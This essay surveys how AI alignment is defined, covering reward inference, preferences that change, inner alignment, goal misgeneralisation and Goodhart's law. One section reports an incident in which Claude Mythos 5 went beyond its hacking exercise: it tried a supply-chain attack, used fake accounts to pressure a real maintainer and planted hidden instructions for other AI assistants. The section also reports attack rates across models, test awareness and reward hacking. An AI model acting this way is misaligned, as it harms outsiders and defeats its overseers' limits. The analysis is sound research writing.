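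- *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the 2017 result and discusses learning how rewards lead to behaviour from cases in which the reward is already known. For someone like Tom, researchers would first need to find similar people whose real wishes they knew.

A system could also experiment on the user. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) models a user who chooses repeatedly among options that either succeed or fail. Suppose Tom remembers all his wins but remembers half his losses as wins. A bet that wins 20% of the time will seem to him to win 60% of the time. He will act exactly like an unbiased person whose bets really win 60% of the time, and an observer who sees only the actions can only guess which of the two he is.

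Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, by making an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user stops choosing it, while a confident, biased user continues. The test can fail for biases that do not depend on the user's beliefs, and it requires the observer to make the user's choices fail on purpose.

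Ratings have a similar weakness. When raters split evenly between two answers, developers usually conclude that the answers are about equally good. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) points out that one answer may be much better in a way that raters find hard to notice. Suppose that A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is worst. B is obviously better than C, but A's advantages are subtle. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but the standard model gives each answer a single score, and B's large margin over C raises its score above A's.

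Xing also proves that any set of scores can fit any set of ratings, given suitable assumptions about the raters' attention and default tendencies. The poker problem therefore also arises in the data that developers use to train chatbots. Response times and eye movements can provide some of the missing information, as Xing illustrates with data from a perception task.

Another response is to accept the uncertainty. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) keep every reward function that fits the evidence and choose the option with the best worst-case result across them. This can work once assumptions have narrowed the set. If the set still contains both a reward function and its opposite, a choice that does well under one does badly under the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) takes the practical view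 that training on human feedback can produce useful systems even though it only partly identifies the reward.

The theorem therefore does not make alignment impossible, but it does mean that whoever chooses the assumptions about error also helps to choose the objective. If one developer treats Tom's late-night transfers as mistakes and another treats them as preferences, they will infer different "true objectives" from the same bank statements.

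### Preferences that the system can change

Even an assistant that knew exactly what Tom wants now would have a problem if his wishes changed, especially if it had helped to change them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow.

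Now suppose that developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. In training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she ends up truly content with a way of eating that might have horrified her at the start.

To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues let θ stand for a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions affect which θ comes next. Sometimes no course of action is best under every reward function the person could come to have. "Maximise the user's reward" then has no definite meaning until someone chooses which reward function to use.

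In a simple example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. If the system judges each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, it breaks even after two showings and comes out ahead from the third, so over any longer period its best plan is to convert him. Using his original preferences throughout would protect him. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, a system following the same rule would keep him one and push him back if he began to change his mind.

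Carroll and colleagues compare eight readings of the objective and find a flaw in each.

| Reading | Whose judgement counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Can reward making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the system influenced them |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
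| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Rules out helping them to improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, provided the system does not alter how they change | May allow little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Limits what the system can do and still permits some manipulation |
| Privileged | Whichever version designers consider correct | Requires a moral choice by the designers |
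| Unambiguously desirable | Every version the person could become, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | May allow only doing nothing |

Developers may adopt one of these readings without meaning to. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time come closest to the real-time reading. The usual method of training chatbots resembles the final reading, because people rate an answer after it has influenced them. A chatbot can then score well by flattering its raters or hiding information from them.

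More data would not remove the difficulty, since the analysis already assumes that the system knows every reward function and how its actions would change it. The mathematics also provides no way to tell good influence from bad, since the numbers in Bob's example could equally describe a music teacher and a reluctant pupil who comes to love the piano.

One reply is that fixed preferences are a useful simplification. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider it reasonable for short interactions that have little connection to a person's wider social life. They add that some preferences change only because the person learns something, so a system can aim at what the person would want with better information. This works if Tom has never added up his losses, but not if his tastes change without his learning anything new. Even short interactions are not always safe, since clickbait can get a click now but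 lose the site its readers' trust later.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that a system should follow some changes in moral preferences and ignore others. For example, it should give more weight to a later judgement if the person has thought it through. To apply this, developers would have to know why each person's judgement changed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the danger of missing changes altogether, when developers collect feedback once and the model keeps acting on those preferences after its users' preferences have changed.

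*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while interacting with AI. If developers measure only satisfaction, they cannot tell a system that respects its users from one that has taught them to want what it provides. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to help people reflect and work out what they value before the system acts on it. Such a conversation could help Tom, but it might also change what he values, so the system's designers still need some idea of which kinds of influence are legitimate.

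Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a simpler reason. People manage to help friends and relatives whose wishes change, usually in acceptable ways, without any general theory, so an assistant may not need one either. That is a fair answer for someone who wants a decent assistant, but accepting it means giving up the idea that the assistant has one objective to maximise.

### Values that are not a ranking

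The arguments so far have mostly relied on the assumption that a ranking of options can represent what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this the *preferentist* approach and argue that it misrepresents human values.

Their first complaint is that a preference doesn't include the reasons behind it. Suppose Tom's wife prefers that he not bet. If she is worried about money, she may not mind a free poker night with friends. If she is bothered that he hides his gambling, she may mind the poker night too unless he tells her about it. A system given only her ranking cannot predict how she would judge this new option. In their account, people construct preferences from values such as honesty and health, and a system needs some understanding of these values to predict what someone would endorse in unfamiliar situations.

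Second, people sometimes have no preference to discover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may not prefer either option, yet the two may not be equally good, since a small bonus for moving might not settle the choice. A utility function cannot represent this because it gives each option a single number, so one must rank higher or the two must be equal. A system that relied on such numbers might steer people into a career or a way of life before they had decided what they wanted.

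They also argue that ordinary reward functions cannot easily represent values that extend over time. These functions add up points for each step, but whether an action today keeps a promise depends on what someone said last week. A reward function can reflect this only if the designer includes the relevant history in its description of the present.

They propose aligning a system with the standards of its social role instead of with preferences. For a general assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not assume it knows exactly what someone wants, and it leaves hard choices to the person. It may put a person's deeper values ahead of an immediate request, and it does not harm others on a user's behalf. In Tom's case, it might show him his losses, ask whether he wants a limit, and refuse to use his wife's money without her agreement.

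They think existing training already does something like this. Raters usually answer questions such as how well a response follows the instructions, so they judge it by a standard rather than report what they would want for themselves. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) applies the idea more directly. It gives a language model only the name of a role, and models in other roles then criticise its answers. The reasoning is that a role conveys both values and a sense of how to apply them, which a list of principles cannot fully capture. The method works only if someone picks a suitable role.

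*Position* (2026) argues that even coherent and legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. An older proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is that a superintelligent system should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had longer to think. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that this process would produce a single coherent result, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) doubts that it is useful to imagine a hidden human goal that AI must help us discover.

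The best defence of modelling a user's objective as preferences is that a model can be useful without being literally true. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept this. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or do maths homework, they can usually weigh cost against quality or time against comfort, so representing their preferences with a single score does little harm. They object to using such a score for an assistant that helps with every part of someone's life.

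*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) offers another defence, which treats rules of rational preference as standards that people can agree on in advance. For example, if someone prefers A to B and B to C, the system infers that they prefer A to C instead of asking and perhaps getting an inconsistent answer. This is a sensible way to prevent circular rankings, but it doesn't provide a ranking when someone has none, as in the choice between two countries.

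Under the proposal to use roles, a specified objective can still miss its target, which is now a shared standard. Developers have to turn "a good assistant" into written principles or questions for raters, and these may not capture what people meant when they agreed on the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that an assistant has to learn what each user prefers in order to help. Even so, a system that meets the standard may sometimes refuse what its user wants.

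## The objective a trained system learns

Even if developers write a specified objective that exactly matches what Tom wants, a system trained on it may pursue something else. The usual definition compares only the specified and true objectives, which is enough for a robot that is given a goal and searches for a plan to achieve it, like the one that makes tea. With a neural network, developers don't write in a goal but adjust the numbers inside the network until its behaviour scores well on the specified objective, and networks that have learned quite different objectives can score equally well.

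### Outer and inner alignment

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguished a system's purpose from any goal the system itself has. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in the bottle, but it does not look for ways to do so. They reserve the word *optimiser* for a system that searches through possible actions or plans and picks those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for network settings that score well. The network it finds may be an optimiser too, for example if it has learned to compare plans. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, with "mesa" meant as the opposite of "meta".

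Programmers choose the objective that the training algorithm uses, but not the one the network learns, because training keeps whatever performs well on the specified objective. The usual definition of the alignment problem describes the *outer alignment* problem, which is to make the specified objective match what the programmers intend. The *inner alignment* problem is to make the network's own objective match the specified one.

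In the paper's example, an agent earns a point for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things therefore earn the same rewards in training. If the doors are later blue and the maze contains other red objects, the first agent still reaches the door, while the second navigates just as skilfully to a red object.

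Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selects organisms roughly for how well they pass on their genes. Human brains pursue other goals, and people who decide not to have children may achieve their own goals while doing badly by evolution's standard. They offer the comparison only as an illustration and do not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

In this strict sense, inner alignment is a problem only for networks that contain an objective and search for ways to achieve it. Hubinger and colleagues admitted that researchers understood very little about when training produces such networks. Their paper also defines a looser notion, the *behavioural objective*, which is the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from a system's behaviour. By this definition, even a bottle cap has an objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap.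 Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies here, so behaviour alone cannot show which of many reward functions a system is pursuing. Researchers can still test a system in situations where the likely goals would lead to different actions.

### An agent that ignored the coin

The first experimental demonstrations used small networks that played simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The agent earned 10 points for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated varied training levels so that the agent could not rely on memory, but the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels, the researchers put the coin in random places that the character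 could reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the right-hand end.

They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Their formal definition separates it from incompetence. An agent has misgeneralised if it earns little reward in the new setting and its behaviour there is better explained by the pursuit of some goal than by a rule with no goal. An agent that fell into the first pit would also miss the coin, but its fall would not be evidence that it was pursuing a goal.

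The number of coins collected can make the agent look better than it is, because an agent that runs right often hits one by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later version of the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

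More varied training made the agent much more likely to learn the right goal, even when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering the coins across the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere in a level. But designers can only vary the training this way if they realise which two goals it fails to distinguish. Langosco and colleagues expect this problem to be common, because complex environments contain many proxies, and a proxy may be easier for a network to learn than the intended goal.

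In CoinRun, the designers wanted the agent to get the coin, and the reward function specified exactly that in both training and test levels. By the usual definition, there was no alignment problem. The agent still did the wrong thing, so a perfect specification is not enough to guarantee the right behavior.

The training levels could be counted as part of the specification, which then failed to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. The boundary between a flawed specification and flawed learning is blurry. In another of the 2021 experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither object is a yellow line, so the reward function does not determine which choice was correct, and the answer depends on what the designers meant. But counting the levels as part of the specification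 preserves the definition only if "specified objective" covers everything that shapes the network, including the data and the training method. Nobody could check in advance whether an objective in that sense matches what they want.

A correct specification is not always necessary either. Suppose developers reward the vacuum robot for collecting dirt, but seal its bag during training so that it cannot dump any. The robot might learn to leave floors clean, and keep doing so after someone unseals the bag. It would then do what its owner wants despite its faulty specified objective. The owner cares whether the learned objective matches the true one, and the specified objective matters because it is the part that developers can write.

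### Trying to do what someone wants

In April 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of alignment that does not mention a specified objective. Under this definition, called intent alignment, an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He compared an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. The assistant may still misunderstand an instruction or fail to see that a side effect matters, and better knowledge would make the assistant more useful but no more aligned.

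In Christiano's example, an AI goes to the shop to buy apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but the operator really prefers oranges. Whether the AI is "trying to do what the operator wants" depends on how we read the phrase. On the *de re* reading ("about the thing"), the claim is false, because the operator wants oranges and the AI is not trying to get oranges. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), the claim is true if the AI is trying to do whatever the operator wants, and it is, even though it is wrong about what that is. Christiano meant the de dicto reading, so the AI is aligned.

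The de re and de dicto readings also differ when an AI buys the right fruit. A system that pursues oranges is aligned de re as long as the operator prefers them. If she stops preferring oranges, it keeps buying them, while a system that is aligned de dicto stops once it finds out. Christiano also expected an aligned system to decide whether to ask her, based on how much the choice matters, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be.

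A system can be aligned under Christiano's definition but misaligned under the mismatch definition. Suppose the operator mistakenly writes "apples" on her shopping list when she wants oranges, and the assistant buys apples because the list is its best evidence of what she wants. The assistant is aligned under Christiano's definition because it was trying to do what she wanted, even though the specified objective differs from the true one.

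Now suppose she correctly writes "oranges". The assistant understands her but buys apples, because training gave it a tendency to buy whatever the shop is promoting. If her request is the specified objective, there is no mismatch with her true objective, but the assistant is still misaligned by Christiano's definition. If her list instead says "whatever fruit I like" and a well-meaning assistant guesses wrongly, she gets the wrong fruit, but the assistant is not misaligned by either definition.

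Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, argued in the discussion that followed that Christiano's definition picks out the more dangerous failures because it separates a system's motivation from its competence. A system that is trying to help can still make mistakes, but it is much less likely to cause something like human extinction. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, doubted that only failures of motivation are urgent. A system that tries to help could give people new powers faster than their moral judgement can adapt, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Christiano's definition would treat these as failures of competence, and Dai worried that people would then take them less seriously.

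Christiano conceded that his definition was very imprecise. It is unclear what it means for an AI to be "trying" to do something, and he thought "what the operator wants" was even more problematic. He also warned against equating a system's motives with the objective its developers trained it on. Dai asked how bad a system's errors could get before it no longer counted as trying. For example, a program might follow a hand-written method for working out what its user wants, and the method might always miss one thing the user cares about deeply. Christiano had no formal test for such cases. He thought a more exact definition would be easier to find once research had progressed.

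### Whether language models solved specification

When language models began to give sensible answers to moral questions, some people concluded that a large part of the alignment problem had turned out to be easy. Barnett (2023) made a careful version of this case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, arguing that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 weakened older claims that human values are hard to specify. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had long warned about advanced AI, had made those claims.

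Yudkowsky and Soares gave examples similar to Midas's wish. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone wants to save his mother from a burning building but wishes only for her to be farther from its centre, a wish that throwing her out of the building would satisfy. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

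Barnett divided the problem into two tasks: producing a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and getting an AI to care about maximising that function. He argued that MIRI's writers had presented both as hard. He also argued that GPT-4 was great progress on the first, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a reasonable judgment. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had predicted AI would fail to understand them.

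Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because developers have to get something equally complex into the AI's preferences, not just its predictions. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would not make the machine work.

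Other commenters on Barnett's post found weaknesses on both sides. One observed that a machine could also get moral verdicts by dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answered, and nobody thinks telephones make alignment easier. Others replied that a stranger is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. Another asked how Yudkowsky could know that GPT-4 predicted human preferences without having them. And one pointed out that a more capable model makes every goal easier to specify, including the bad ones. Alignment then depends on whether training finds the goal we want more easily than the others.

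Barnett is persuasive about the old examples. In both stories, the trouble starts when someone describes poorly what they want, and he was right to expect that language models would not make that kind of mistake if asked to fill a cauldron. But a function that evaluates outcomes well helps only if the system's actions depend on it, and researchers have since tested whether they do.

### Stated judgements and behaviour

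In 2025, Betley and colleagues took language models already trained to behave well and trained them further on code with security flaws. According to a summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also began to behave in toxic ways in response to general prompts, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model. It did not appear when the researchers used secure code or presented the insecure code as educational.

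The educational version is the most informative comparison because its code was still insecure and only the apparent purpose had changed. The models plausibly learned something about the kind of assistant that would give people unsafe code without a good reason. The specified training objective concerned only code, but the models' behaviour changed far beyond it. Training on code is also unlikely to have erased the models' knowledge of human values, so the result suggests that a model's behaviour can get worse while its knowledge stays much the same.

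A real incident allowed a more direct comparison between what a model says and what it does. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

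In the worst case, the AI attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others will use. It submitted such code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

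The model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether it attacked them because it thought they weren't real. They went back to the point before the model submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of its earlier work, which it relied on to continue. They inserted as many as 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it directly about the situation.

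With roughly four clarifying facts about the maintainer, Mythos 5 described an attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section with the instruction DO NOT ATTACK, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

The researchers compared seven models in this way. All except Anthropic's Opus 5.5 often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

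This looks like the assistant that understands the request and ignores it. But Mythos 5 also gave reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, so it might instead resemble the assistant that buys apples by mistake. The poor quality of those reasons makes an innocent mistake less likely. For example, the model often argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless mistakes would presumably have sometimes supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", and they suspect that training favoured conclusions that allowed the model to finish its tasks.

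Christiano's definition is hard to apply to such a system. Mythos 5 was trying to complete the exercise, which the testers wanted, and its conclusions about the limits of the exercise suited that aim. Two people could accept every result and still disagree about whether it was trying to do what the testers wanted. UK AISI avoids this issue by defining alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". Mythos 5 failed by that standard, whatever it was trying to do.

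It is also unclear whether the model's answers show what it took into account while it worked. Of the runs in which models attacked, between 11% and 57%, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. A direct question may prompt a judgement that the model would not otherwise make during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. This weakens the case for taking hope from GPT-4's good verdicts, since a model can give the right verdict when asked without applying it when it acts.

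To see how common the behaviour was, the researchers put eight models through 100 simulated exercises, at least twice each. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
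| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less. The attack rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

Both trends are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test. Anthropic's later models did so much more often, so they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it had concluded that no real people were involved. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, accept that this may have driven some of its behaviour but remain concerned. They found that the model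 often reasoned about the scope of the exercise and then attacked targets outside it. It often asked for permission, and it treated an automated message as authorisation.

The two models that attempted no deliveries, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, differed in the main reason their written reasoning gave for holding back. For Opus 5.5, it was that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. For GPT-5.5, it was practical obstacles. The researchers could not verify these reasons, but if they are accurate, GPT-5.5 might attack more often where attacks are easier. The two models may therefore have different aims despite having the same score, like the door-seeker and the red-seeker.

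The incident does not show whether the fault lay in outer or inner alignment. If training rewarded finished tasks regardless of method, the specified objective was wrong and the model learned it faithfully. If training penalised attacks on outsiders but the model learned only to condemn them when asked, the specified objective may have been right, but the model failed to learn it. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which, because they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model.

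## What an incomplete objective costs under strong optimisation

Even if a system pursues exactly the objective its developers specified, people may lose a little or a great deal if that objective omits something they care about. Russell's 2014 warning about omitted variables suggests that the loss can be severe. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modelled such omissions mathematically and proved when they can do unlimited damage.

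### A world with limited resources

In the model, a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), describes the state of the world. Each number measures an *attribute* that a human cares about, such as health or free time. The human's utility, U(s), rises with every attribute, and so does a cost function, c(s). Resources are limited, so only states with c(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ.

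The human can change the world only through a robot. The robot's objective is a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot moves the world through feasible states towards the highest proxy utility it can reach, and the human knows nothing else about how it will behave.

By Theorem 1, if the proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes, and the world settles in some state s*, then every omitted attribute k ends up at its minimum value, bₖ (that is, s*ₖ = bₖ). To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase proxy utility, so the world would not yet have settled.

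Optimising an incomplete objective does not have to be bad for the human. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two attributes, x and y, whose sum can be at most 5. True utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The robot moves everything from x to y, but each unit it moves loses the human 1 unit of utility and gains 2, so the human would have done the same. The robot does harm only if, at some point, moving more from x to y loses the human more utility than it gains.

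### A content feed in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a system that recommends online content to illustrate how optimising an incomplete objective can turn out badly. The designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. To represent the limits on users' attention and screen space, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require that A² + B² + C² + D² be at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure but community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers use A + B as the proxy.

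Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue or engagement. The table shows a system that raises A and B equally and lowers C and D equally.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy, A + B | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7) | 12 | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

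At first, raising the proxy also raises true utility. Because the limit applies to squares, a small cut in C allows A to rise by about seven times as much. This ratio falls as A grows and C shrinks, and beyond (5, 5, 5, 5) each increase in A is smaller than the cut in C that allows it. In the last step, the proxy rises by about 0.14 while true utility falls by about 1.86. The proxy rises throughout, so a designer who watched only the proxy would not see true utility begin to fall.

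The damage is limited, however. The designers end up about 12% below where they started and 29% below the best they could have had. Even if C could go below zero, the system would gain nothing by pushing it there, because C² would be positive and use up resources again.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the condition for unlimited damage, which is that for every utility level u, the set of states that the cost function allows and whose utility is at least u, {s : c(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}, is *compact*. Then for any u, any continuous, increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute, and any omitted attribute k, there is a threshold for bₖ below which optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or lower. Conversely, if this is true of every such proxy, the sets must be compact.

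A compact set includes its boundary and does not extend without limit in any direction. Here, compactness means that a large enough change to the world in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Compactness fails in Neth's example with x + 2y, because x can fall without limit while y rises to compensate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness holds, under some technical conditions, if the benefit of an attribute per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

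Another of Neth's examples shows why the lower bound matters. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If y cannot fall below 0, the robot ends with x at about 4.25, and true utility is also about 4.25. If y can fall to −100, the robot lowers it to −100. This raises x only to about 4.32, and true utility drops to about −95.7. The robot gives up 100 units of y to gain about 0.07 units of x because y has no weight in its objective.

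The theorem therefore shows that an omission leads to disaster if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, not that every small omission does. Whether an attribute can fall that far depends on the world. Neth points out that if y cannot fall below 0 and the world starts at (2, 2), compactness holds but the robot leaves the human slightly better off, raising true utility from 4 to 4.25. From (3, 3), the same robot reduces true utility from 6 to 4.25.

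Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower bound. Such a function can't become arbitrarily low, but optimising a proxy can still lead to a poor result. He suggests looking instead at the feasible states that are best for the human. If some omitted attribute is above its minimum in all of them, then by Theorem 1 a robot that optimises the proxy cannot settle in any of them. This supports the more modest and more easily defended claim that people end up with less than they could have had, though not always less than they had before.

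### Attributes with the wrong weight

The theorem covers proxies that ignore an attribute completely. Many real objectives include every important attribute but give some the wrong weight, which does much less harm in the content feed. If the system gives A and B twice the weight of C and D, it settles near (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), where true utility is about 19 out of a possible 20. The designers end up worse off than at the start only if the system gives A and B more than seven times the weight of C and D.

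Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study a machine whose behaviour reflects a mixture of its evaluation score and the principal's real objective. They adapt an economic model in which employees neglect tasks their employer cannot measure. In the content feed, a system that gave equal weight to the score A + B and true utility would value C and D half as much as A and B, so it would also end up at about 19. Wang and Huang prove that the machine in their model always falls short of the best result and never puts more effort into unmeasured qualities than would be best.

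Wang and Huang expect reward hacking to get worse as machines use more tools, because pairs of tools can go wrong in ways that neither tool would alone. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Evaluation covers a shrinking share of the possible problems unless its budget grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. They conclude that reward hacking becomes more severe "without bound". But no quality in their model can fall below zero, so with any given set of tools, the loss cannot exceed the value of the best possible result.

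Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a more worrying result about wrong weights. They consider proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but may trade the attributes off at different rates than people would. For any feasible state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some such proxy has that state as its unique optimum, however little people like it. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With some trade-off rates, it gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

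Cross and colleagues also show that an agent's objective can agree closely with what people want and still lead to catastrophe. A rail junction has four settings, and the agent rates three of them exactly as people do. It gives its highest rating to the fourth, in which two trains crash, so an agent that optimises hard enough will choose the crash. With a million settings, agreement on all but one would still allow this mistake. These proofs show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. They also admit that one of the proxies they construct is not especially natural.

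Learned rewards can also confuse means with ends. People may rate a situation highly because it leads to something good, and a system trained on their ratings may treat that situation as a goal in itself. For example, if raters prefer a full larder to an empty one, a kitchen robot might learn to collect ingredients and never cook them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, in a simple example, that even slight confusion of this kind can cause severe misalignment.

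### Goodhart's law

Economists have a saying about proxies: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it to a remark Charles Goodhart made about monetary economics in 1975. Keith Hoskin later reworded it and Marilyn Strathern made it popular.

Majka and El-Mhamdi treat a proxy as the sum of the true goal and an error. They model stronger optimisation as raising a threshold and keeping only the outcomes whose proxy score exceeds it. The effect on the goal depends on how common extreme values are. If the goal and the error are independent, both follow a bell curve, and the goal has twice the variance of the error, then about two thirds of a very high score reflects the goal, and further optimisation keeps improving the goal. The proxy becomes less useful for ranking the top outcomes,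 but they call this case "benign" because the goal still rises.

If extreme errors in the measure are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the highest scores probably come from extreme errors. Optimising the measure then eventually becomes useless, or harmful if large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the expected value of the goal can fall without limit in the worst case. Goodhart's law is therefore a tendency that depends on the kind of error in the measure.

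In these models, harm comes from selecting outcomes by a faulty score, just as a university that admits only the applicants with the highest marks will select some who were just lucky. The harm in the content feed comes instead from taking resources away from what the score omits. Similarly, if a school drops music lessons to raise its marks, its pupils lose those lessons even if the marks are perfectly accurate.

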